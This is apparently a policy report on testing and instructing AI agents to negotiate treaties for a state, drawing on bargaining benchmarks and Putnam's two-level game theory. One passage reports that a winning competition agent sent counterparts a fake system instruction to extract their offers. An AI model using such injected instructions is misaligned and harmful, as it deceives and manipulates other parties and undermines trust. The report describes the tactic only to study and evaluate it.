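Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth paying for, and the participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues. But the models were assigned at random, and the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. A ministry would also be less able than these employees to notice that a weaker model had got it a worse deal. The employees saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while A's officials will see only one treaty.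 If it gives them 49, they may be satisfied with beating their floor by 4 and never learn that a better agent would have got 53.

### Testing the instructions along with the model

Some of Anthropic's employees told their agents to bargain hard. After accounting for the higher asking prices these employees had set, the company found no significant effect of these instructions on what they earned or paid. The MIT-led competition, however, suggests that instructions matter a great deal.

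In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people to write instructions for AI agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents over matters such as the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job contract. They scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but earned fewer points per deal, and the opposite was true of dominant agents. When failed negotiations counted as zero points, warm agents did better overall than cold ones, while dominance helped only in haggling over a single price.

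MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the agents in a negotiation competition. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, but it won little because other agents walked away so often. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its role, priorities and walk-away point before every negotiation. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its talks, among the highest rates in the competition. The same rate would have been the second lowest in TERMS-Bench, so agreement rates from different tests can't be compared.

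The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by sending counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final. The counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 percent of agents. Those ratings came from AI agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that such ratings correlate fairly well with human ones. An agent like this might do well for A in one season but leave it with a hostile neighbour in the next.

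The competition did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. The conflict with Anthropic's result may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's employees made a few remarks in a short interview, while the contestants had days to refine whole prompts and could test them in practice negotiations. Either way, a ministry that tests a model with generic instructions and then gives it a different mandate has not tested the agent that will negotiate for it.

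Choosing the agent that sounds most like a diplomat would also be a mistake. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied about 4,000 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private over a map of Europe and may break any promise. They used a language model to label eight tactics in the players' messages, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more territory in the same game year. But the strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was only 0.24, and players who are already doing well may have more to discuss.

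Three small models then wrote messages for 1,000 situations from these games. They used the tactics in different proportions than people did, and extra training on messages from successful phases of play narrowed the difference. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games, so this is not evidence that a more human style gets better results.

### What the deal delivers

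*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closest to what states actually do. Six invented countries bargain over tariffs and trade shares once a year for five years. When two countries sign a deal, software checks that the terms are possible and applies them. Exporters deliver what their capacity allows. A score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply targets.

One agent, which reasoned step by step before each move, reached agreement 75 percent of the time and scored 57.1. Another, TACTIC, kept records of what earlier deals had delivered and how each partner had behaved. It reached agreement 85 percent of the time and scored 68.8. All five agents in the comparison rank in the same order on both measures, so a ministry that looked only at agreement rates would have picked the highest-scoring agent. The results therefore don't really support Kong and colleagues,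 who take them as evidence that agreement is a poor guide to value.

A second experiment gives a better reason to measure delivery. Two versions of TACTIC had the same tools within a game, but only one kept lessons about past deals from one game to the next. Both started with scores of about 58. In the last three of 20 games, the version that kept lessons averaged 73.2 and the other averaged 65.2.

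The simulation also shows how deals can go wrong. Sometimes the agents agreed on warm language about market access that never became a valid term, or the exporter couldn't supply what it had promised. A country could also meet one target but damage its trade balance, or give one supplier 30 percent of its market, leaving 70 percent for all the others.

A's treaty could fail in similar ways. Suppose A gives up 2,000 tonnes of fish for 20 more points of observer coverage, which it values equally. If B can find only half the extra observers, A has given up 2,000 tonnes for coverage it values at 1,000.

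TradeWar's numerical results are weak evidence. Its economies follow fixed formulas, the same team designed both the test and the winning agent, and every language-model agent in it ran on GPT-4o-mini, which came last in TERMS-Bench.

### How far the results carry over to states

Almost no published research directly evaluates AI for diplomatic negotiation. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluate AI for statecraft. Seven of these use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five directly study military decision support, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes and the balance between interests and ethics in international events. None is about treaty bargaining. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may run secret evaluations, and a search of abstracts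 will miss some papers, but the public literature is clearly tiny.

They also explain why it is hard to build. In TERMS-Bench, the experimenters knew both sides' limits, but real states conceal theirs, and A's ministry will never know for certain that B would have gone to 60. The ministry can therefore calculate its agent's share of the surplus only during practice talks. In the real talks, it can calculate only the gain over its own floor, and only if it has judged parliament correctly.

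States also have no agreed right answer to test against. A's fishing ports might prefer 55 with no observers, while its environment ministry would take 50 with an observer on most trips. Whoever sets the relative value of fish and observers decides which agent wins the trial. Pozniak and Sania call defining success "partly a political act", and they want evaluations to reward systems that make such trade-offs explicit. They add that how the parties reach an agreement, including the order of concessions and how trust slowly builds, often matters as much as the terms. None of the bargaining experiments above measures whether an agreement lasts.

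Some of the results should still apply to diplomacy. The warning about agreement rates is arithmetic, so it applies to any negotiation. Weak models will probably accept some bad treaties despite their instructions, because a treaty is harder to value than a price. The rankings are much less useful, since most of these models already have successors.

The advantage of warmth is the hardest to predict. Neighbours who negotiate every year have good reason to stay on friendly terms. But warm agents did better in the competition because fewer of their talks collapsed, and states that badly need a deal seldom let talks collapse. For such states, a warm agent's main advantage would shrink, and it would still get weaker terms.

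### Depending on a supplier

Most ministries would rent a model that a company runs on its own computers. The company can store what officials type in, while the ministry may not get a full record of what the model did. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments have limited means to scrutinise the systems they use, and that suppliers have commercial reasons to disclose little. A should insist on a contract that gives it complete logs, and find out which country's courts could order the supplier to hand those logs over.

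Companies also update their models, so the model tested in March may differ from the one that negotiates in October. State A can ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier retires it. Even a fixed version has weaknesses, and if State B rents the same one, B can search its own copy for tricks that will work on A's.

A foreign government can cut off access to a model entirely. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). They returned on July 1. A ministry that had spent the spring testing one of them would have lost it for 19 days, with no say in the decision. If the ministry had been using the model to negotiate with the United States at the time, the US government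 could have shut it off during the talks.

American officials have argued that a supplier's control over its model is a danger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the government could use Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one.

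The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But if the argument holds for the Pentagon, it holds at least as well for a foreign ministry, which has much less influence over an American company. The dispute also shows that suppliers have views on what governments may do with their models, so A should read a model's terms of use before building a delegation around it.

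A could reduce these risks by keeping a second supplier ready, or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If A runs an open-weight model itself, the logs stay in its building, the model changes only when A changes it, and no foreign official can withdraw A's copy. But A's staff have to run the system and protect it from intruders.

### States that can't buy the best

If stronger models win better terms, poorer states could lose a little in each of many negotiations and, like the employees with Haiku, never notice. States that rely on old or cheap models could do much worse, as the contracts in Liang and Xu's weakest tier suggest. In June, the US government forced the most advanced models off the market, and a state on bad terms with Washington can't count on access to such models at any price.

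On TERMS-Bench, Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model that can run on a single well-equipped server, won more surplus than GPT-5.5. A ministry could therefore have done well without the most expensive model, at least when bargaining over a price. Any government could also afford a program that blocks deals below the floor, which would prevent the worst mistakes but not mediocre terms.

Unequal testing may be the larger problem. A rich ministry can pay specialists to build practice counterparts, run thousands of negotiations and read the transcripts, but the Central African Republic's four diplomats in Geneva cannot do the same. States could share some of this work through a regional bloc, which could maintain one set of practice talks and tell its members how each model performed, while each member kept its minimum acceptable terms private. The bloc would have to keep some of the practice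 talks unpublished, because public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models.

### A test procedure

Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on narrow, well-defined tasks, with a written specification for each and a comparison with how people do the work now. For A's quota talks, that could look like this:

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down what each term is worth, what parliament will accept and what score counts as a pass. If the ports and the ministry value observers differently, keep both valuations and score every deal twice.

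2. Invent the practice talks, with different numbers from the real ones, so that the supplier can't learn A's floor from the trial. Give B a generous limit in some talks, a tight one in others, and leave no zone at all in about a third. Some counterparts should bluff, some should flatter and some should threaten to leave.

3. Run each candidate with its full mandate and tools, in A's role, against models from several suppliers and against diplomats who play B. Leakage tests belong in the same trial. Give the same talks to a human delegation and to the rule that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance, and drop any model that can't beat the rule.

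4. Report the four measures separately, and make bad deals a matter of pass or fail. This takes more runs than officials might expect. If an agent accepts no bad deal in 30 talks without a zone, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. After 300 clean talks, A can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent.

5. Take the best practice treaties to the people who would have to carry them out. Port officials and inspectors can work through a normal season and a bad one, and say which terms would fail.

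6. Cut off the model halfway through a practice negotiation and give the records to a diplomat. If the diplomat can't work out what the agent has offered and why, the ministry isn't ready to depend on it.

7. Freeze the model version, the mandate and the tools. Repeat a fixed part of the trial shortly before each round of talks, and if the scores move by more than their usual variation, let people negotiate until someone has found out why.

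## Writing the agent's mandate when parliament must approve the deal

A's ministry has tested a model and now has to tell it what to negotiate for. If the ministry writes its own limit, 40, into the mandate, the agent will treat anything from 40 to 60 as a possible deal. Against an easy-going counterpart, it might settle at the midpoint, 50. Parliament would ratify the treaty, and nobody would notice the mistake. Against a tougher one, it might accept 42, because that is 2 thousand tonnes above the limit in its mandate. If the minister signed that deal, parliament would reject it and A would have no treaty.

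Human negotiators have the same problem, and the standard account of it comes from Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*.

### Bargaining abroad and at home at the same time

Putnam starts from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. In each capital, a faction already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it alone. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, but his closest advisers suspected he "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to put more pressure on the United States over oil imports. The governments carried out nearly everything they had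 promised.

Putnam based his image of two tables on cases like this. Party figures, government agencies and interest groups sit at the domestic table, and a sensible move at either table can be ruinous at the other. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he spent as much time negotiating with Congress and domestic groups as with trading partners. For analysis, Putnam treats the talks (Level I) and the decision at home (Level II) as successive stages, but in practice they overlap. Negotiators consult before making a first offer, try out possible terms at home, and sometimes give up because they expect to lose the vote.

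Both sides have to ratify the same text. If A's parliament changes 52.5 to 54, it has in effect rejected the treaty, unless B agrees to the change. Members therefore have to choose between the treaty and no treaty, even if they would prefer a better one. So what a member would vote down matters more to the person writing the mandate than what the member wants.

A's failure to ratify 42 is what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government can't get its deal ratified. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but prefers to cheat. Congress caused a real case of the involuntary kind when it refused to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that American negotiators had already agreed to give up. Inspections and penalties can deter cheating but can't supply the votes for ratification, so the two problems need different remedies. At the Bonn summit,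 the leaders included no protection against cheating in their deal, but they worried throughout about whether Carter could keep his promise on oil.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened, because a government that regrets a deal may blame its parliament. After the rejected treaty at 42, B may suspect A of this. Even if B believes A, B has reason to ask for more next time, because a promise that parliament may reject is worth less.

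### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

The terms parliament will accept depend heavily on how bad it would be to have no agreement. Members of parliament from A's ports can be demanding if the ports expect a good season without a treaty, but they will accept much less if the ports fear that the stock will collapse. For this reason, Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in the ones they do make.

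Voting rules and political habits also affect the size of the win-set, the range of deals the legislature would approve. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set because the government can count on its own members' votes. Publicity often shrinks it by drawing in people who have little to lose if the talks fail.

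Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set through side-payments, which are benefits offered to win over particular supporters. Carter's White House offered public works projects and other inducements to senators wavering over the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that a government should value a side-payment by how much it raises the chance of ratification, not by its total worth to the country. If A's government is four votes short, an extra 2 thousand tonnes spread across the whole fleet may change nobody's mind. Letting boats from one port land their catch in B's harbours might win that port's four members and require almost nothing of B, but an agent that scores packages only in tonnes would choose the extra quota.

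Negotiators also have interests of their own. They may want a success to show voters, want foreign pressure to help them pass a policy they already favour, or have their own idea of the national interest. In practice, they can veto a deal that doesn't serve these interests. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty, which perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted with certain reservations. Britain and France could have accepted those reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them.

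Electoral pressure can still affect a negotiation conducted by an AI agent, because the minister who writes the agent's mandate has a seat to lose. A minister who badly needs a treaty before an election can set low minimum terms for the agent to accept.

### How a strict parliament can win better terms

A parliament that refuses 42 makes the ministry's job harder, but it can also help the ministry negotiate. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that negotiators often gain power when the other side can see that they are unable to concede, for example because the law limits what the executive may accept. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Koenig and Slapin (2004), who study treaty negotiations in the European Union, call it the "strength of weakness paradox".

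Suppose A's parliament raises its floor from 45 to 55 thousand tonnes, and B knows it. The zone of agreement then runs from 55 to 60, and the even split moves from 52.5 to 57.5. A gains 5 thousand tonnes without making a better argument. The gain depends on B believing that the floor is real, which is a problem in itself. If B does believe it, every 2 thousand tonnes added to the floor raises the even split by 1 thousand, until the floor passes 60. At a floor of 62 there is no deal, even though A's ministry would gladly have taken 50.

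Encouraging parliament to be strict is risky unless the ministry knows B's limit well. Say B's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 54. With a floor of 45, an even split gives A 52.5 or 49.5, on average 11 thousand tonnes above the ministry's own limit of 40. With a floor of 55, A does better if B's limit is 60, getting 57.5, but there is no deal if it is 54, so the average gain falls to 8.75.

### The conditions that later models add

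Schelling and Putnam argued mostly in words, and later political scientists modeled the same idea mathematically. The models show what follows from a set of assumptions and are not in themselves evidence of how governments behave, but they are useful to A because they specify when a strict parliament stops being an advantage.

Too much strictness is one such case, as the floor of 62 suggests. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) finds that without elections, the conjecture holds only if the legislature is not too hawkish. Elections weaken it further because the executive can't fully predict the legislature's preferences. Under that uncertainty, deeper divisions in government make ratification more likely to fail and reduce the executive's influence over the foreign country.

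How well a government knows its own parliament matters more than how strict the parliament is, at least for getting a treaty ratified. In the model in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993), a government that is uncertain only about the other state may or may not gain from domestic constraints, but it has no special difficulty with ratification. A government that is uncertain about its own domestic actors can lose the ratification vote, although it may still do better on average than it would without any constraint.

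B may also have a strict parliament. If A's floor rises to 50 and B's limit falls to 55, the even split stays at 52.5, so neither side gains. But the zone shrinks from 15 thousand tonnes to 5, and a small misjudgement by either side could prevent a treaty. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that a highly constrained negotiator does better against one whose constraint is low or medium. When the sides lack information about each other, however, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both worse off than if neither had been constrained.

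Whether a ratification constraint helps the executive also depends on whom the executive represents. According to Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, a nationally elected president benefits from being constrained. But an executive whose voters differ from those of the ratifying legislators, as may happen in coalition governments, can end up worse off. Suppose A's fisheries minister comes from a city party that wants cheap fish and good relations with B, but needs the votes of a coastal party. If the coastal party's minimum demand is high, A may well get more fish, but the minister's own voters will dislike the treaty.

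A reputation for toughness can backfire. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose leaders based on the deals they expect each to get. Hawks may then reject agreements that would benefit both states and, in extreme cases, accept worse deals than doves would.

These results depend on how a model describes bargaining. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objects that Milner and Rosendorff's use of Nash's solution rules out compromise that one should expect. The 57.5 figure above also relies on Nash's solution. The historian Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's theory. The models agree with common sense that a government needs to know what its own parliament will pass, and this matters for the mandate.

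### Estimating what parliament will pass

If officials ask members of parliament for the minimum they would accept, members may overstate it because they know how the answer will be used. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, finds that polling domestic groups before negotiations can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint. A member who would accept 45 may say 50 to make the agent bargain harder. If B's limit is 60, the exaggeration benefits A by moving the even split from 52.5 to 55, but if B's limit is 48, it prevents a deal that parliament would have passed.

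The ministry should therefore check members' stated minimums against evidence that is harder to fake, such as their votes on earlier fishing treaties, their reactions to past quotas and what their ports depend on for income. Officials can also describe a complete treaty and ask members whether they would prefer it to a year without one, which is the choice parliament will face.

The result will probably be a set of probabilities rather than a single floor. The invented figures below show what the ministry might write down. A rejected treaty counts as no gain over the ministry's own limit of 40.

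| A's share (thousand tonnes) | Chance that parliament ratifies | Gain over 40 if it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 95% | 12 | 11.4 |
| 48 | 80% | 8 | 6.4 |
| 45 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 42 | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |

Conceding from 52 to 48 lowers the deal's expected value to the ministry by 5 thousand tonnes, not just the 4 thousand conceded, because it also makes the vote harder to win. An agent can take that into account only if it has the whole table rather than just a floor. By the same figures, accepting 42 is almost worthless to the ministry, even though 42 is above its limit.

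The ministry has to do the same exercise for B with much less information. Putnam reports that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. The ministry should mark anything in the mandate about B's parliament as a guess, so that the agent doesn't treat it as fact.

### Stating the trade-offs

A floor in tonnes stops working once the treaty has several terms. Suppose A's parliament has 100 members and ratifies by simple majority. Thirty follow the government and will support any treaty that gives A at least 45 thousand tonnes. Another 36 represent fishing ports, want at least 54 thousand and don't care about observers. The remaining 34 worry about the fish stock and will support any treaty that puts observers on at least 40 percent of trips. B would let A have up to 60 thousand tonnes with no observers, but that limit falls by 2 thousand for every 10 points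 of coverage, so at 40 percent coverage it is 52 thousand.

A's government can win the vote with either of two treaties that B could accept. A treaty at 54 without observers gets 66 votes, and a treaty at 45 with 40 percent coverage gets 64. But if the ministry lets each group write the line it cares about most, the mandate will demand both 54 and 40 percent coverage. All 100 members would support that treaty, but B would refuse it.

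Putnam warns about mandates of this kind. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each department sets the position on its own issue, he argues, other governments will almost certainly reject the resulting package. He also argues that a divided country can find it easier to make a deal than a united one. If the 34 members who want observers held out for 54 instead, like the ports, A's government would lose one of its two routes to a majority. Binding instructions that commit the negotiator to one route in advance would have the same effect.

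A mandate should therefore specify how much each term is worth relative to the others, and where those values stop applying. For example, A's mandate might give no value to extra observers once coverage passes 60 percent. It should also list the combinations of terms that can win a majority, so that the agent doesn't choose a package that scores well but that parliament would reject.

### How much a short interview tells an agent

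In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away. They had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and a Claude agent then negotiated for them with other people's agents. Participants also ranked ten books by interest so the company could check whether their agent ordered each pair of books the same way they did.

After a five-minute chat, the agents' order matched on 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would match on 50 percent. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

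The agents traded well once the market opened. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. This is to be expected, since trading skill helps an agent get what it ranks highly, and a mistaken ranking leads it to pursue the wrong book. Similarly, A's agent could haggle well over observers and still give up too much for them if the mandate didn't specify their value to A.

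Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The ministry can borrow the ranking test. Before the talks, officials write ten possible treaties and rank them without showing the agent their answers. The agent then ranks the same ten from its mandate alone. The pairs they order differently show where the mandate is unclear, and officials can correct it before B sees an offer. A ministry should want a much better match than 61 percent. It can spend weeks on the interview instead of five minutes, but its preferences about a treaty take more explaining than a person's taste in novels.

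### The person who writes the mandate

Even officials who want the same thing may write mandates that lead to different treaties. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Every participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, could rehearse them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on the surplus their agents won. Other people bargained over the same car directly with each other.

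The experimenters chose this design to give everyone the same goal, so differences in taste or willingness to take risks should not have affected the results. Yet outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. The characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 16.9 percent of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. Embeddings, which represent text as numbers, explained 63 percent. Some effects of gender and personality ran in the opposite direction from those in human negotiations, so a good negotiator won't necessarily write a good mandate. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

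Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference, which seems to contradict Project Swap. Both results may be right, because how much a factor explains depends on how widely it varies. Imas and colleagues compared playbooks from many people, while Anthropic chose the alternative instructions itself. In the book market, the interviews also supplied people's preferences, whereas everyone in the car experiment wanted the same thing and differed only in how they told the agent to get it.

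Neither experiment involved a parliament, and disputes over a car or a book can be settled within a day. But the finding about authorship suggests an easy precaution for A. Three officials could each draft a mandate from the same approved list of goals, and the ministry could test all three in practice talks. If one draft produced an average share of 54 and another 50, the ministry would know which did better while it could still choose between them.

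### What an agent does with a vague instruction

Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, so the agent has to fill the gaps, and its principal can't see exactly how it will.

Suppose A's mandate is to secure "a fair share" and "good relations with B". A fair share could mean 50 thousand tonnes, which is half of the total catch; 52.5 thousand, which divides the gains from a deal evenly; or 58 thousand, if A's boats have caught that much in a typical year. A human diplomat with ten years in the ministry might know which one the minister means. A model will probably use whichever reading is most common in its training data or best fits the tone of the talks. If it uses 50 thousand, A gets 2.5 thousand tonnes less than an even division of the gains would give it, without any official having decided to make that concession.

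"Good relations" is worse, because B's diplomats can exploit it simply by saying that another thousand tonnes would mean a great deal to the friendship. The ministry could limit the damage by capping what the agent may concede for the sake of the relationship. For example, the mandate could let the agent concede up to 1,000 tonnes in total for this purpose and require it to ask before going further.

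Some vagueness is useful. A ministry that doesn't know what port access is worth should say so, since an invented number would be as misleading as silence. But it should then require the agent to ask officials about it. The agent can also restate the whole mandate in its own words and numbers before the talks, so officials can see whether it has interpreted a word like "fair" as a specific number, such as 50.

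### Setting limits and deciding when the agent must ask

Asking about everything would leave the agent with little more authority than a messenger. Asking about nothing would return the ministry to the treaty at 42. With the ratification chances above, A's mandate might include rules like these:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A's share is 48 or more, and the mandate covers every other term | Makes or accepts offers, subject to final approval |
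| A's share is at least 45 but below 48 | Asks the ministry first |
| A's share is below 45 | Refuses, and a separate program blocks any such offer |
| B proposes a term with no stated value, such as port access | Asks what it is worth |
| B links the quota to another treaty | Hands the talks to a diplomat |
| The mandate has expired | Stops making offers |

The gap between 45 and 48 is a margin for error in the vote count. It should be wide when officials know little about parliament and narrow when they have just counted votes. The ministry may also give the floor of 45 only to the separate program, so that B cannot get it out of the agent.

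When the agent consults officials, it should send them the package, what it would concede and get in return, and its estimate of what happens if A refuses. For example, it could ask, "B offers 46 with 40 percent coverage. This could pass with the votes of members who want observers, but probably not with the ports. Shall I explore it?" This is more useful than "May I accept 46?", which an official can't answer without reconstructing the talks.

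### Whose instructions count

For Liang and Xu, the central question about a delegated agent is whether it advances its principal's economic interests. That test suits a company better than a state, which has several principals who may disagree. Putnam suggests treating "state" as a plural noun.

Parliament's position is the simplest to write into a mandate, because its floor limits what A can deliver. The ministry may still aim below the current floor if it has a realistic plan to change votes, such as compensating the ports. It should then include the plan in the mandate and tell the agent to ask before relying on it.

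Disagreement between ministries is harder, because both sides may be entitled to their view. Suppose the fisheries ministry attaches no value to observers, while the environment ministry values 10 points of coverage at 2 thousand tonnes. Three possible treaties then look like this:

| Treaty | Fisheries ministry's score | Environment ministry's score |
|---|---|---|
| 55, no observers | 55 | 55 |
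| 50, 40% coverage | 50 | 58 |
| 53, 20% coverage | 53 | 57 |

The treaty at 53 is neither ministry's first choice, but it is close to the best for both. An agent can find compromises like this faster than two ministries exchanging memos. It should report both scores and let the cabinet choose. Averaging them would give the two ministries equal weight, which is a political decision that no one has authorised the agent to make.

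The agent also needs a rule for whose messages to obey. If the fisheries ministry tells it to hold at 55, and the environment ministry later tells it to trade fish for observers, it might well follow the newer message or try to satisfy both. Only one named official should be able to change the mandate, and the agent should treat all other messages, including those from ministers, as information. Human delegations also need this rule.

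Some instructions come from outside the government. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that AI agents may also reflect the objectives of developers, platform providers or advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals". For instance, a supplier might have trained its model to be agreeable to keep customers. The ministry didn't ask for this trait and may not notice it until the agent is negotiating with a rude counterpart.

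A minister may also want to use the agent as Schmidt used the Bonn summit. If the cabinet won't accept observers, A's environment minister could tell the agent to let B appear to force them on A. Human negotiators can arrange this in a private conversation, but an agent needs a written instruction, so parliament has a better chance of finding out if it can see the mandate after the talks.

### Updating the mandate when politics changes

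A vote count can go out of date within days. Suppose a boat from B rams a trawler from A halfway through the talks. Newspapers cover it, and members who had never thought about fishing quotas now want to look tough. The minimum parliament will accept rises from 45 to 50. The agent's mandate still allows it to settle at 48, so it accepts a treaty that parliament would have approved a week earlier but will now reject.

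The minimum that parliament will accept can also fall. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was negotiating a loan programme with Italy, and its demands for austerity met strong opposition from unions and left-wing parties. Putnam describes how the IMF's negotiator consulted them directly and rebuilt the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, without giving up the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, then withdrew when factions within the party fell out. If officials had updated a mandate only after the first change, it would have been wrong until the update and wrong again once the Communists withdrew.

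A's mandate should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps two weeks in quiet times and two days near an election. Certain events should end it early, such as a change of minister, a coalition partner's threat to leave or a collision at sea. Officials then recount the likely votes in parliament and issue a new version, and the software records which version was in force for each offer.

If the agent has already offered 48 when the floor moves to 50, the ministry has to withdraw the offer, and a diplomat should tell B and explain what happened. B will be annoyed, but it would have more reason to be if it signed at 48 and A's parliament then voted the treaty down.

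## Making the agent's promises and threats believable

Suppose A's agent tells B that it will walk away from any share below 55, and that A's boats will stay within whatever quota the two states agree on. B has reason to doubt both the threat and the promise. A's ministry may later change the agent's instructions and settle for 50, and A's fleet may overfish next summer despite the promise.

These doubts need different remedies. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation involves a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. States have to settle on one of many deals they would all prefer to no deal, and then stop one another from cheating on it. An agent can do something about B's doubt that it will hold out for 55, but much less about overfishing, because it doesn't command the fleet.

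### Why a state might break a deal it wanted

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* asks why two states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. They may misjudge each other's strength, but Fearon shows that war is possible even if they know everything about each other. War can then result from the commitment problem, in which both states prefer the same settlement to war but can't trust each other to uphold it because no higher authority will enforce it.

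Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal can't retaliate.

A state that is growing stronger has the same difficulty. In an example of Fearon's model with invented numbers, two hostile states share a gas field that yields 100 units a year forever. Each values next year's gas at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole field is worth 1,000 units. A war costs each side 100 units and gives the winner the field. Today the declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 600 units to it and 200 to the rising state. If they instead split each year's gas 65 to 35, the declining state gets 650 units and the rising state 350, so both prefer the split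 to fighting.

Next year, however, the rising state's chance of winning a war will be 70 percent, and it will be able to cut the declining state's share to 20 units a year without provoking one. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's gas, the declining state gets only 100 units now and future shares worth 180. It does much better by attacking today. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over assets that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

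Even if a perfectly honest agent wrote the 65–35 split into a treaty, the declining state would still have to worry about what the other government would do next year.

The fishing quota is a much easier case. A and B will meet again every year, neither can eliminate the other, and each can answer cheating by cheating back. A's agent can propose terms that make retaliation easier. For example, if both states report catches monthly and release fishing licences in quarterly batches, a state that cheats gains at most a few months of extra fish before the other responds.

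The main finding of Fearon's 1998 article is that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose A can sign now for 52.5 thousand tonnes a year, or go one season without a treaty and then get 57. If the treaty lasts one year, waiting is pointless. If it runs for ten years, signing now gains A a total of 75 thousand tonnes over its annual floor of 45, while waiting gains it 108 thousand over the nine years that remain. B can make the same calculation, so both may wait. Short treaties weaken this temptation, unless each year's quota becomes the starting point for the next.

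### Sending an agent that can't give way

A negotiator who is free to concede will struggle to convince anyone that it won't. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he will refuse. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker has made impossible to abandon or has arranged to be worse off for abandoning.

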